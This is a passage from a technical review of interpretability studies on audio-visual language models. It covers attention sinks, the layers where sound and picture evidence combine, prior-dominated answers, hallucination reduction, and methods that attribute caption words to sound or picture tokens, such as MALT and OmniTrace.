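The result is clearest for sound information in picture tokens. Cross-modal sinks made up 21% of those tokens but produced 58% of the full effect, while the same number of unimodal sinks produced 7%. The difference was smaller for picture information in sound tokens, and it almost disappeared when each group had only 30 tokens, at 1.45 points against 1.27. In the smallest model, the 3-billion-parameter video-SALMONN 2+, restoring every sound token had no effect, so there was no effect to trace to particular tokens.

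These effects are also small compared with the effect of restoring the sound tokens themselves. In audio-dominant clips, restoring the states of the sound tokens had an effect of 63.72 points, compared with 9.61 for all the picture tokens. Cross-modal sinks may therefore hold most of the information that passes between sound and picture tokens, but much more of the evidence about the sound remains in the sound tokens.

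The results also depend on the type of corruption. Adding noise to the sound gave nearly the same results as setting it to zero. But when Jung and colleagues replaced the encoder's output with its average, sinks among the picture tokens scored 3.6 points, barely more than random tokens (3.3) and less than object tokens (4.1). They say this result is consistent with their findings, but for audio-dominant clips it doesn't support the claim that sinks hold more than objects do.

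How they identify cross-modal sinks also raises a difficulty. When many sound tokens attend to a picture token, information flows from the picture token to the sound tokens, not the reverse. Restoring that picture token could have a large effect because so many others read it, even if it stores no more about the sound than its neighbours do, so the test doesn't separate stored information from influence.

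### Using sinks to reduce invented objects

Jung and colleagues also used these tokens to change captions. In one example, a model recognised a zebra in the picture but mistook its call for a bark, and wrote that a dog was barking in the background. Invented objects like this dog tended to appear when the model's attention to unimodal sinks was higher than usual. Their correction increases attention to cross-modal sinks, reduces attention to unimodal ones, and mixes the resulting word probabilities with the original ones, giving the corrected probabilities more weight when unimodal sinks dominate.

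On about 360 animal clips, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 48.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 37.7% to 25.1% for video-SALMONN-o1, both 7-billion-parameter models. On a broader set of VGGSound clips, Qwen's share fell only from 30.7% to 29.7%, and the invented share of all objects mentioned rose slightly, from 20.7% to 21.7%. The method also made generation 3.7 times slower and, on the animal clips, lowered a combined measure of how correct and complete the object mentions were from 55.2 to 52.4.

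The researchers reversed the intervention so that it favoured unimodal sinks, which should have made captions worse if those sinks caused the errors. On the animal clips, the share of objects in the captions that were invented rose from 37.1% to 41.7%, but the share of captions with at least one invented object fell slightly, from 48.2% to 46.8%. The method works best on the kind of clip that inspired it, and the reverse test only partly supports the explanation of why it works.

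### Three definitions of a sink

Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that late attention to sinks did not contribute to the answer, while Jung and colleagues found that sinks hold information from the other modality. These findings are compatible because they concern different tokens. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) had already shown how much the definition of a sink matters.

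| Study | Which tokens count as sinks | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Suharitdamrong and colleagues | Picture tokens with unusually long vectors at layer 31, usually the first in a frame | A few |
| Jung and colleagues | Tokens that most often exceed a threshold in two chosen dimensions, counted over all layers | A quarter to a half of the input |
| Yoo and colleagues | Tokens with a value above 100 and more than 1,000 times the layer's median | Usually one per layer |

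Jung and colleagues took their threshold for sink tokens from research on image models. Yoo and colleagues found that a similar threshold labels most tokens in the deep layers of Qwen2.5-Omni as sinks, including tokens on a helicopter when the question was whether a helicopter was visible. Jung and colleagues also noticed that more tokens pass the threshold in deeper layers, so they ranked tokens by how often each one passed. But "sink" usually refers to rare tokens, and a category that includes half of the input doesn't isolate them. Jung and colleagues' patching results still hold for the tokens they chose, whether or not those tokens are called sinks.

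Sinks under the strict definition are also useful because they act like a constant in an equation. When nearly every token gives weight to the same sink, the model adds the sink's value vector to nearly every token's output. Yoo and colleagues removed this pattern by setting the largest number in the sink's key vector to zero. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 61.3% on one set of video questions and from 54.1% to 48.6% on another. The model apparently relies on the constant, even if it contains nothing about the clip. The sink in the system prompt stayed available when Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked attention to sound and picture, which may be one reason the blocking was harmless.

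Research on other models also suggests that sinks have more than one role. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that sinks passed on from an image encoder contain a coarse summary of the whole scene and help with some tasks. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025), by contrast, found sinks in the speech recogniser Llama-AVSR at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as the markers around the sound and video segments.

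A token could therefore collect information in the middle layers, pass it on, and still attract attention later when nothing depends on it. Jung and colleagues' results fit this, since restoring states in ten-layer windows had the largest effect in the middle layers. But it is not clear that any token does both. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the picture sinks that Suharitdamrong and colleagues describe do not appear until layer 31, after the exchange is over. Researchers could test the idea by restoring those frame-start tokens in the middle layers, then blocking attention to them at the end.

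### Where sound and picture come together

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different uses of the word "integration".

| | Selvakumar and colleagues | Suharitdamrong and colleagues | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Free captions | One letter from four options | One label from 20 options |
| Clips | Matched and mismatched | Ordinary videos | One input determines the answer |
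| Intervention | Blocks generated words from reading sound or picture | Blocks links between sound, picture, question and last token | Restores states at tokens of the other modality |
| Measure | Judged quality of the caption | Probability of the answer, and accuracy | Probability of the label |
| Layers with the largest effect | Last | Early to middle for exchange, late for question to answer | Middle |

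Jung and colleagues measured when sound and picture tokens exchange information, while Selvakumar and colleagues measured when that information enters the caption. Their results are compatible because a model can exchange the information in its middle layers and add it to the caption in its last ones.

The two studies disagree on whether sound and picture tokens still contribute directly to the output near the end of the network. Both tested the same 3-billion-parameter model over almost the same layers. When Selvakumar and colleagues blocked picture tokens in the final layers (27 to 35 for a nine-layer window), captions changed a great deal. When Suharitdamrong and colleagues deleted sound and picture tokens after layer 26, multiple-choice accuracy changed by a point or less.

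Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the apparent late integration in captioning may just be attention to sinks. This is a good objection to the rise in attention to video that Selvakumar and colleagues plotted in the late layers, but it doesn't explain their knockout results. Blocking that attention made descriptions of the picture 40% worse, which should not happen if the late layers attend only to empty sinks.

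The difference in task is a better explanation, and Suharitdamrong and colleagues say that captioning may use another route. A multiple-choice prompt already contains the possible answers, so the model can mark the right option in the middle layers and output its letter at the end. An instruction to describe a clip has no words such as "siren" or "dog" where that information could collect, and a caption needs far more detail than one letter. Kim and colleagues saw a smaller change of this kind when they removed the answer options from their video questions.

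The other difference is the use of mismatched clips. In ordinary clips, sound and picture usually support the same answer, so losing one of them in the late layers may not matter. Two experiments would help separate the explanations. One would delete all sound and picture tokens after layer 26 while the model writes captions. The other would ask multiple-choice questions about mismatched clips and block vision in the late layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues name mismatched clips as a next step for their method.

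Other evidence on the late layers is mixed. *SAGE* (2026) found that the early and final layers of an image model attend to nearly the same regions regardless of the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with it. However, *OmniDrop* (2026) found that attention in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni picked out the relevant part of a video at layer 31. Among the chunks with the most attention, the share that were relevant was below 0.6 in early layers and peaked above 0.7 from the middle layers onward. Sinks therefore do not fully explain late attention, though a layer may attend to the right place without adding anything the answer still needs.

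Fang and colleagues also traced their four kinds of information through the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and VITA-1.5. Information unique to the picture became relevant to the answer first. Information unique to the sound came later, as did synergy, which stayed small. In one example, the late synergy dropped sharply when they kept the clip but changed the question from "Is the violin playing the high pitch?" to "Which instrument is being played?". How important the late layers look may therefore depend on whether a question requires both inputs. The method measures when information affects the model's decision, so sound and picture tokens could have exchanged that information several layers earlier.

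### A default answer that takes over

A model may also fall back on a habitual answer that neither input supports. Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) call this prior dominance in *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop. They tested VideoLLaMA 2-7B-AV, a 7-billion-parameter model, on whether sound and picture match in clips such as a barking dog paired with engine noise.

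Using the logit lens, the researchers found that the model's top answer stopped changing after layer 25.5 of 28, give or take one. They then switched off attention heads in layers 14 to 27 one at a time and found 21 whose removal caused more failures. These heads were concentrated in layers 15 to 18, from which the researchers infer that the model detects the conflict in those layers and overrides it later. *Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs*, a companion abstract for ICML 2026, states more strongly that the model detects conflict early but "overwrites it during generation".

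The evidence for detection is thin. The researchers tested each head on 100 clips and counted it if the failure rate rose by at least one percentage point, which could mean a single extra failure. They acknowledge that the threshold has no statistical basis. The late settling point is also hard to interpret without the same measurement on clips whose sound and picture agree. If answers on those clips also settle at layer 25, that is just the layer where this model's answers become readable. Sudheer and colleagues call their evidence correlational and propose weakening the supposed default in layers 20 to 24 to see whether the answers improve.

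Their evidence that the model falls back on a default answer is stronger. Three kinds of fine-tuning, meant to tie sound more closely to picture, changed how often the model answered "yes" from 56% to 35% but left accuracy at about 50%. Of 59 captions, 42 began with some version of "A person is playing a musical instrument", even when neither the sound nor the picture supported it.

A second model, InternVideo2, scored 60.1% on the full benchmark and 27.8% on conflicting clips. The researchers take the low score to mean that the conflict actively misled it. But "no" was the right answer for 92% of the conflicting clips, so a model that ignored the clips and said "yes" at random 76% of the time would get the same score. InternVideo2 may therefore have defaulted to "yes" for reasons unrelated to the conflict.

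Late override appears in both this study and the one on captions, but the causes could differ. In Selvakumar and colleagues' experiments, blocking the picture improved the descriptions of sound, so the picture was interfering. If the cause were instead a habitual answer, blocking the picture should help much less. Nobody has yet tested this by blocking the picture in VideoLLaMA 2-7B-AV on the conflicting clips used by Sudheer and colleagues.

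### Larger models

These experiments cover models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Jung and colleagues wanted to include the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Omni but did not have enough memory. Selvakumar and colleagues list Qwen3-Omni among the models they used to check their findings, but the additional internal results they describe are for MiniCPM-o 2.6, VideoLLaMA 2.1 and InternOmni. Making a model larger may not remove the bias, since Qwen3-Omni did worse than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni on Chen and colleagues' mismatched sounds. That comparison does not show whether the larger model loses the sound in the same layers.

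Findings about sinks may be especially hard to transfer between models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) compared ten vision-language models and found strong image sinks in seven. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same vision encoder with different language models. Sinks took 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B, 24% in InternVL3.5-8B and 66% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Smaller models in a family had weaker sinks, so results from the 3-billion-parameter model in this dispute may understate how much late attention goes to sinks in a larger model.

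## Attributing single caption words to sound, picture and earlier text

A captioning model chooses words one after another, and different words can rest on different evidence. In "a man talks while a baby cries", a model might take "man" from the picture, "baby" from the sound and "while" from phrasing patterns it has learned. Knockout experiments that score the whole caption combine the effects of these sources. Researchers can separate them by explaining one word at a time and treating the caption up to that word as another input.

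### Early heatmaps for single words

Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, made a heatmap for each word of a video caption. Their captioning model used a recurrent network to compress 26 frames into one vector, then wrote a sentence from it. To measure how much a frame supported a word, they ran the model on that frame alone, kept the earlier words of the caption, and recorded the probability, q, that the model gave the word. The frame's loss was

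loss = log(1/q)

If the model gives "skating" a probability of 0.5 based on one frame, the loss is 0.7. If it gives the word a probability of 0.05 based on another, the loss is 3.0, so a lower loss means the frame supports the word more strongly. Regions within a frame were scored the same way.

For a video of a skier, the model wrote "a woman is skating on the snow". The support for "skating" came mostly from patches of snow and very little from the skier, which may explain the mistake. On photographs, the brightest point of the map fell inside the right object for 50.1% of noun phrases, barely more than the 49.2% achieved by always choosing the centre of the picture.

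Keeping the earlier words means that, after "skating on the", the model might predict "snow" from almost any frame. All the frames then have similar losses, and stretching those losses onto a scale from 0 to 1 turns tiny differences into bright and dark areas. Ramanishka and colleagues noticed that this made words such as "a" and "is" seem to have a location. Running the model on one frame also removes all evidence of change between frames.

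For image captions, *RISE* (2018) replaced the single region with many random masks, which can show several parts of the picture at once. *Explain and Improve* (2020) used relevance propagation to attribute each word to both the image and the earlier words. It found that captioning models sometimes produced words from learned sentence patterns without using the image. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* describes a recent method for models of images and text. The method searches for compact regions that are both sufficient and necessary for chosen words, and compares the regions' influence with that of learned language patterns.

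### Splitting a word's logit

*How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* extends attribution to sound. Its method, MALT (Multimodal Attribution via Logit Tracing), runs the model once more over a finished caption and divides each word's logit among the tokens that the model attended to. In one clip, a man is visible while a baby cries outside the frame. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, picture tokens contributed more than sound tokens to "man" but less to "baby".

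The logit of "baby" is the dot product of the model's final vector and a fixed vector for that word in the output layer, so it measures how far the final vector extends in the direction of the word's vector. Each layer only adds to the model's vector, so MALT can work backward from the last layer and measure how much each addition contributed in that direction.

To do this, it fixes three sets of numbers at the values they had during the run: the attention weights, the factors that rescale vectors before each step, and the gates that control how much passes through the feed-forward blocks. With the attention weights fixed, an attention layer just adds up weighted value vectors. The contribution of token p in one layer is

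c(p) = Σ αₚ (R · Wvₚ)

where αₚ is the attention weight, vₚ is the token's value vector, W is the layer's output matrix, R is the direction traced back to that layer, and the sum runs over attention heads. Suppose R is (1, 2), the weight is 0.3 and Wvₚ is (2, 1). The contribution is 0.3 × (2 + 2) = 1.2. If Wvₚ were (2, −3), it would be −1.2, so the token would count against the word. MALT keeps these signs, unlike the shares that Dr. SHAP-AV reports for speech recognisers.

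The feed-forward blocks are harder to divide because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the same vector. Suppose one quantity is 3, with 2 from the sound and 1 from the picture, and the other is 4, with 1 from the sound and 3 from the picture. Of their product, 12, the two sound parts contribute 2 × 1 = 2 and the two picture parts contribute 1 × 3 = 3. The remaining 7 comes from multiplying sound parts by picture parts (2 × 3 + 1 × 1). MALT divides that 7 equally, so the sound gets 5.5 and the picture 6.5. These are the Shapley values for that one product, but the full decomposition is not a Shapley value for the network.

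Adding up the contributions over all layers gives

logit = picture + sound + prompt + earlier text + non-source terms + starting vector

The non-source terms cover tokens before the clip, such as the system prompt, and biases, fixed numbers that some models add to every value vector. The starting vector is the part that the current position already had before the first layer. Across 74,771 tokens from nine models, the sum differed from the real logit by an average of 0.041, or 0.11%.

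MALT can also split a change in the logit. The researchers replaced the video with black frames, kept the caption as it was, and ran MALT again. For words that name the source of a sound, the average falls in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model were

7.02 (picture) − 3.17 (sound) + 0.18 (prompt) − 1.36 (earlier text) + 0.64 (non-source) = 3.31

A minus sign means the contribution rose. The measured fall was 3.30, and the small difference is due to rounding and the omitted starting vector. The picture's contribution fell by 7 logits after the change, but increases from the sound and the earlier text offset over half of that.

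An explanation can be unfaithful even when its contributions add up exactly to the logit. A method that assigned the whole logit to the first frame and zero to everything else would also add up. MALT's contributions are at least based on the model's own calculations, but they depend on what MALT holds fixed. If a siren makes the model attend more to the street, MALT assigns the extra contribution to the picture tokens and gives the sound no credit for redirecting the attention.

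### Sources of sound and sound events

The researchers ran MALT on nine open-weight models, using 300 clips with labelled sound events, though Ola-7B could process only 249 of them. They asked each model for one sentence about the scene and its sounds. They then found the caption words that matched a labelled event and sorted them into source words, such as "baby" or "ambulance", and event words, such as "crying" or "siren". The table gives the percentage of the logit attributed to the picture and to the sound.

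| Model | Source words (picture, sound) | Event words (picture, sound) | Event words with more from sound than picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 41, 5 | 26, 9 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 33, 5 | 21, 8 | 22 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 23, 3 | 15, 5 | 15 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 29, 10 | 18, 12 | 32 |
| Ola-7B | 22, 8 | 14, 10 | 40 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 27, 8 | 15, 12 | 37 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 25, 2 | 20, 4 | 6 |
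| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 4B | 39, 1 | 30, 2 | 0 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 39, 0 | 29, 1 | 0 |

In every model, the picture contributed more than the sound to both source words, such as "baby", and event words, such as "crying", but the sound's share was larger for event words. This makes sense, since a picture can show a baby more clearly than it can show crying. The two kinds of word tend to appear at different points in a caption, which could have produced the difference. When the researchers matched the words by position, the sound's share for event words in the smaller Qwen model fell from 9% to 7%, still above the 5% for source words. The sound's share stayed larger for event words in all nine models.

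Sound's total contribution is small partly because there are few sound tokens. In eight of the nine models, the average sound token contributed more than the average picture token. For event words in the smaller Qwen model, sound contributed 1.83 logits per thousand tokens and the picture contributed 0.51. But the researchers warn against treating these figures as a measure of importance, because they depend on how finely each model divides its input into tokens.

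Comparing percentages between models is also risky, because non-source terms make up 38% to 88% of the logit in the six models that add biases to their value vectors, but only 13% to 22% in the other three. The percentages also depend on the rule used for feed-forward blocks. In the invented example above, crediting each input only through the first quantity would give the sound 8 and the picture 4, while using only the second would give them 3 and 9. For event words in the smaller Qwen model, switching from one extreme to the other raised the share of earlier text from 5% to 28% and cut the non-source share from 59% to 23%. The picture still outweighed the sound in every model under every rule the researchers tried.

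A more basic problem with shares of a logit is that the zero point has no meaning for the model's choice, since adding 10 to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged. If the sound tokens add 5 logits to "crying" and 5 to "wailing", they don't affect the choice between the two. The researchers therefore also subtracted each source's contribution to the highest-scoring alternative from its contribution to the chosen word. For event words, the largest difference came most often from the picture in four models and from the non-source terms in five. It never came most often from sound, perhaps because the alternative often describes the same sound. This comparison explains why the model chose one word over the alternative, which may have little to do with why it mentioned the sound at all.

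### Information that passes through other tokens

MALT assigns a contribution to the token that the model attended to when it predicted the word, even if the information originally came from elsewhere. If the model predicts "barking" by attending to the words "a dog is", MALT assigns the contribution to that earlier text, even when the model wrote "dog" because of the sound. Kim and colleagues found that information passes through earlier text in this way in longer answers about silent videos.

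The same thing can happen between sound and picture. Jung and colleagues used patching to show that some picture tokens hold information from the soundtrack. MALT would count whatever the model took from those tokens as picture, so the picture's share in the table is the share from picture tokens, which may be more or less than the share of the evidence that was visible. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest tracing contributions through several steps as future work.

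### Captions for swapped soundtracks

A better test of MALT uses clips where only one input contains evidence for a word. The researchers chose 25 pairs of ten-second clips with clearly different sound events and swapped their soundtracks, producing 50 mismatched clips. One shows a person hammering nails while the soundtrack plays birds chirping. The table shows which events the captions mentioned and the average contributions to words for the heard event.

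| Model | Only seen | Only heard | Both | Neither | Heard words: picture, sound (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 19 | 2 | 26 | 3 | 0.00, 5.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 21 | 3 | 23 | 3 | 0.09, 5.04 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 35 | 0 | 2 | 13 | too few words |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 28 | 5 | 11 | 6 | −0.49, 7.65 |
| Ola-7B (46 clips) | 13 | 17 | 10 | 6 | −0.04, 4.46 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo (48 clips) | 14 | 3 | 27 | 4 | −0.17, 5.94 |
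| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 31 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 10.40, 16.94 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 4B | 39 | 0 | 2 | 9 | too few words |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 39 | 0 | 3 | 8 | too few words |

In all six models with enough cases, sound tokens contributed more than picture tokens to words for the heard event. In five of them, the picture's contribution was close to zero or slightly negative. This is good evidence that MALT can distinguish the contributions of sound and picture, since nothing in the picture indicated the sound. In the sixth model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, picture tokens still contributed 10.40 logits. They may raise the logits of many words at once in that model, which a comparison with alternative words could test.

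The captions also support the low sound shares for video-SALMONN 2 Pro. Its 8-billion-parameter version mentioned the heard event in only 3 of the 50 captions, so it seems to make little use of sound in this task.

These results cover only the words the models wrote, so they can't explain why the smaller Qwen model left out the heard event in 19 captions that mentioned the seen one. One possibility is that the picture suppressed the heard event in late layers. MALT could help because it can trace the logit of any word, including one the model did not choose. Tracing "chirping" at the point where a caption describes only the hammering would show whether the sound tokens raised its logit and what lowered it.

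### Checking the scores by removing an input

The researchers also compared each contribution with the effect of replacing the sound with silence or the video with black frames. If sound tokens contributed positively to a word, silence should lower the word's logit. Sign agreement is the percentage of words for which the contribution and the fall in the logit have the same sign, leaving out values below 0.1. The last column shows how often removing the modality with the larger contribution lowered the logit more than removing the other modality.

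| Model | Sign agreement, picture (%) | Sign agreement, sound (%) | Same dominant modality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 93 | 48 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 91 | 91 | 82 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 92 | 43 | 90 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 94 | 91 | 82 |
| Ola-7B | 65 | 81 | 68 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 77 | 54 | 77 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 59 | 44 | 57 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 4B | 91 | 61 | 82 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 88 | 65 | 79 |

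Removing an input usually lowers the logit, so the high figures are less impressive than they look. For the smaller Qwen model, predicting a fall for every word would match the effect of black frames 94% of the time, one point better than MALT. For VideoLLaMA2.1, the same guess scores 96% on the picture and 90% on the sound.

The figure for sound in the smaller Qwen model was low partly because the picture compensated, which kept the average logit of source words almost unchanged, so the sign of the change meant little. Agreement was 76% among words to which sound had contributed at least one logit. The size of the sound's contribution also correlated at 0.82 with the fall in the logit, so MALT identified which words depended most on sound even though the signs often disagreed.

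When either the picture or the sound was replaced, the remaining inputs usually contributed more. Replacing the picture with black frames raised the sound's average contribution in every model, except for event words in Audio-Visual Flamingo, where it hardly changed. Replacing the sound with silence raised the picture's contribution in six of the nine models. Earlier text contributed more in every model after either replacement, because the caption still contained words that the model had chosen with the original clip, such as "a baby is", which reveal a good deal about the missing sound.

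Averaging over both orders of removal, as a Shapley value does, accounts for some of this overlap. For the smaller Qwen model, the average matched MALT more often on whether sound helped a word, with sign agreement rising from 48% to 95%. It matched MALT less closely on how much sound helped, with the correlation falling from 0.82 to 0.48.

### Silence is also an input

In both MiniCPM-o models, replacing the soundtrack with silence raised the average logit of the words being tested. In version 2.6, it rose by 0.32 for source words and 0.59 for event words. In version 4.5, it rose by 1.20 for source words and 2.98 for event words, although the 1.20 increase was within the margin of error. The contribution of the sound tokens fell in every case, so the other contributions to the logit must have risen by more than that fall.

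Silence is not a neutral replacement for sound in these models, because a silent track still produces sound tokens. The model may treat those tokens as evidence that the scene is quiet, or respond to them in some less sensible way. When black frames and silence replaced the clip's picture and sound, the median logit of the caption words in MiniCPM-o 4.5 rose from 106.75 to 129.38. The words did not necessarily become more probable, since the logits of all the other words may have risen too. Measuring the gap between each word's logit and those of its alternatives would avoid that ambiguity.

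The researchers repeated the test with faint white noise in place of silence. For source words in MiniCPM-o 4.5, the logit fell by 2.15 with noise, whereas it had risen by 1.20 with silence, so the choice of replacement reversed the apparent effect of sound. For event words, the logit still rose with noise, by 3.54. The correlation between MALT's scores and the effect of removal was near zero (0.03 and 0.01) with either replacement, so silence is not the only reason for the poor agreement. MALT may also be less faithful to this model, but these tests cannot separate the two explanations.

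### AttnLRP, ALTI-Logit and gradients

Several methods made for text models can also score each sound and picture token. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains how these methods differ.

Gradient×Input multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient of the word's logit. It measures how a small change to the input would affect the logit, and its scores may not add up to the logit.

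ALTI-Logit holds the attention weights fixed, as MALT does, and traces the contributions of attention layers back through the network to the input tokens. It leaves the output of each feed-forward block as a separate term and does not trace it further. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) found that, in text models, ALTI-Logit's scores matched known linguistic evidence better than those of common methods based on gradients or erasure.

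AttnLRP is a form of relevance propagation that is also meant to explain the attention weights. When a weight multiplies a value vector, each gets half of the relevance, and the weight's half passes back to the queries and keys that produced it. This could credit a sound for redirecting attention, which MALT cannot do. But the total is no longer exact. If two tokens both have attention scores of zero, softmax gives each a weight of ½, and no part of the input accounts for those weights. Arras and colleagues compare this to a bias that absorbs some of the relevance.

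The MALT researchers adapted these methods to three audio-visual models. Most words depended more on the picture than on the sound, judged by the effect of removing each, so always answering "picture" would have scored well on overall agreement. The table therefore gives the picture-dependent words and the sound-dependent words equal weight as groups, so that always choosing the same modality scores 50%.

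| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B (%) | VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV (%) | MiniCPM-o 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALT | 76 | 74 | 48 |
| AttnLRP | 75 | 74 | 50 |
| ALTI-Logit | 71 | 61 | 51 |
| Gradient×Input | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| Attention weights (three versions) | 50–55 | 50–52 | 50 |

MALT and AttnLRP performed about equally well, and no method did much better than a constant guess on MiniCPM-o 4.5. On the swapped clips, AttnLRP scored sound higher for all 20 heard words in MiniCPM-o 4.5, while MALT did so for 90% and ALTI-Logit for 80%.

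MALT's main advantage is that it accounts for the whole logit. Depending on the model, AttnLRP's token scores added up to a median of only 18–33% of the logit, and ALTI-Logit's to 12–54%. But MALT accounts for the whole logit partly by counting biases as a separate term. In VideoLLaMA2.1, biases made up 76% of the median logit and all other terms 24%, less than the 35% covered by ALTI-Logit's token scores.

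### Finding the seconds behind a sentence

Attention weights did badly in that comparison, but *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used them successfully to find which seconds of a clip supported a sentence. It divided sound and video into one-second units and added up the attention each unit received while the model wrote the sentence, averaged over the last third of the layers. A unit counted as evidence if it received at least 1.5 times the average of the others.

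Summing attention over tokens was essential because one second of video can consist of hundreds of tokens that each receive little of it. When Yan and colleagues looked only at the most attended token in the prompt, it was part of the question about 98% of the time.

One test of OmniTrace hid the top-ranked fifth of the clip and compared the fall in the response's probability with the fall from hiding the same number of random seconds. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, the extra fall was 96% as large as with leave-one-out for video and 77% as large for sound. Leave-one-out needed 41 additional runs for video and 17 for sound, while OmniTrace needed none. The effects for video were small under both methods, as expected when neighbouring seconds contain much the same evidence. In 23% of cases, OmniTrace's top-ranked second fell within the part that people had marked as evidence, hardly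 more than the 21.5% expected by chance.

Asking the model for its sources was less reliable. The same Qwen model gave a valid time in only 31% of its responses about video and 38% of those about sound. Of the 120 sound responses that contained a time span, 32 copied the example from the instructions.

OmniTrace's success is consistent with the poor results for attention in the MALT study. OmniTrace compares seconds only with other seconds of the same modality, and its video clips had no soundtrack, so it was never used to decide between sound and picture. When the MALT researchers used attention for that decision in the smaller Qwen model, it favoured the picture for 97% to 100% of words.

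OmniTrace passed its test on sound in MiniCPM-o 4.5, where silencing the seconds it ranked highest lowered the response's probability more than silencing random seconds. Both versions contained the same amount of silence, so any general reaction to silence should largely cancel out. Researchers could test MALT's scores for that model in the same way, by silencing the seconds that score highest for a word and comparing the result with equally long silences elsewhere in the clip.
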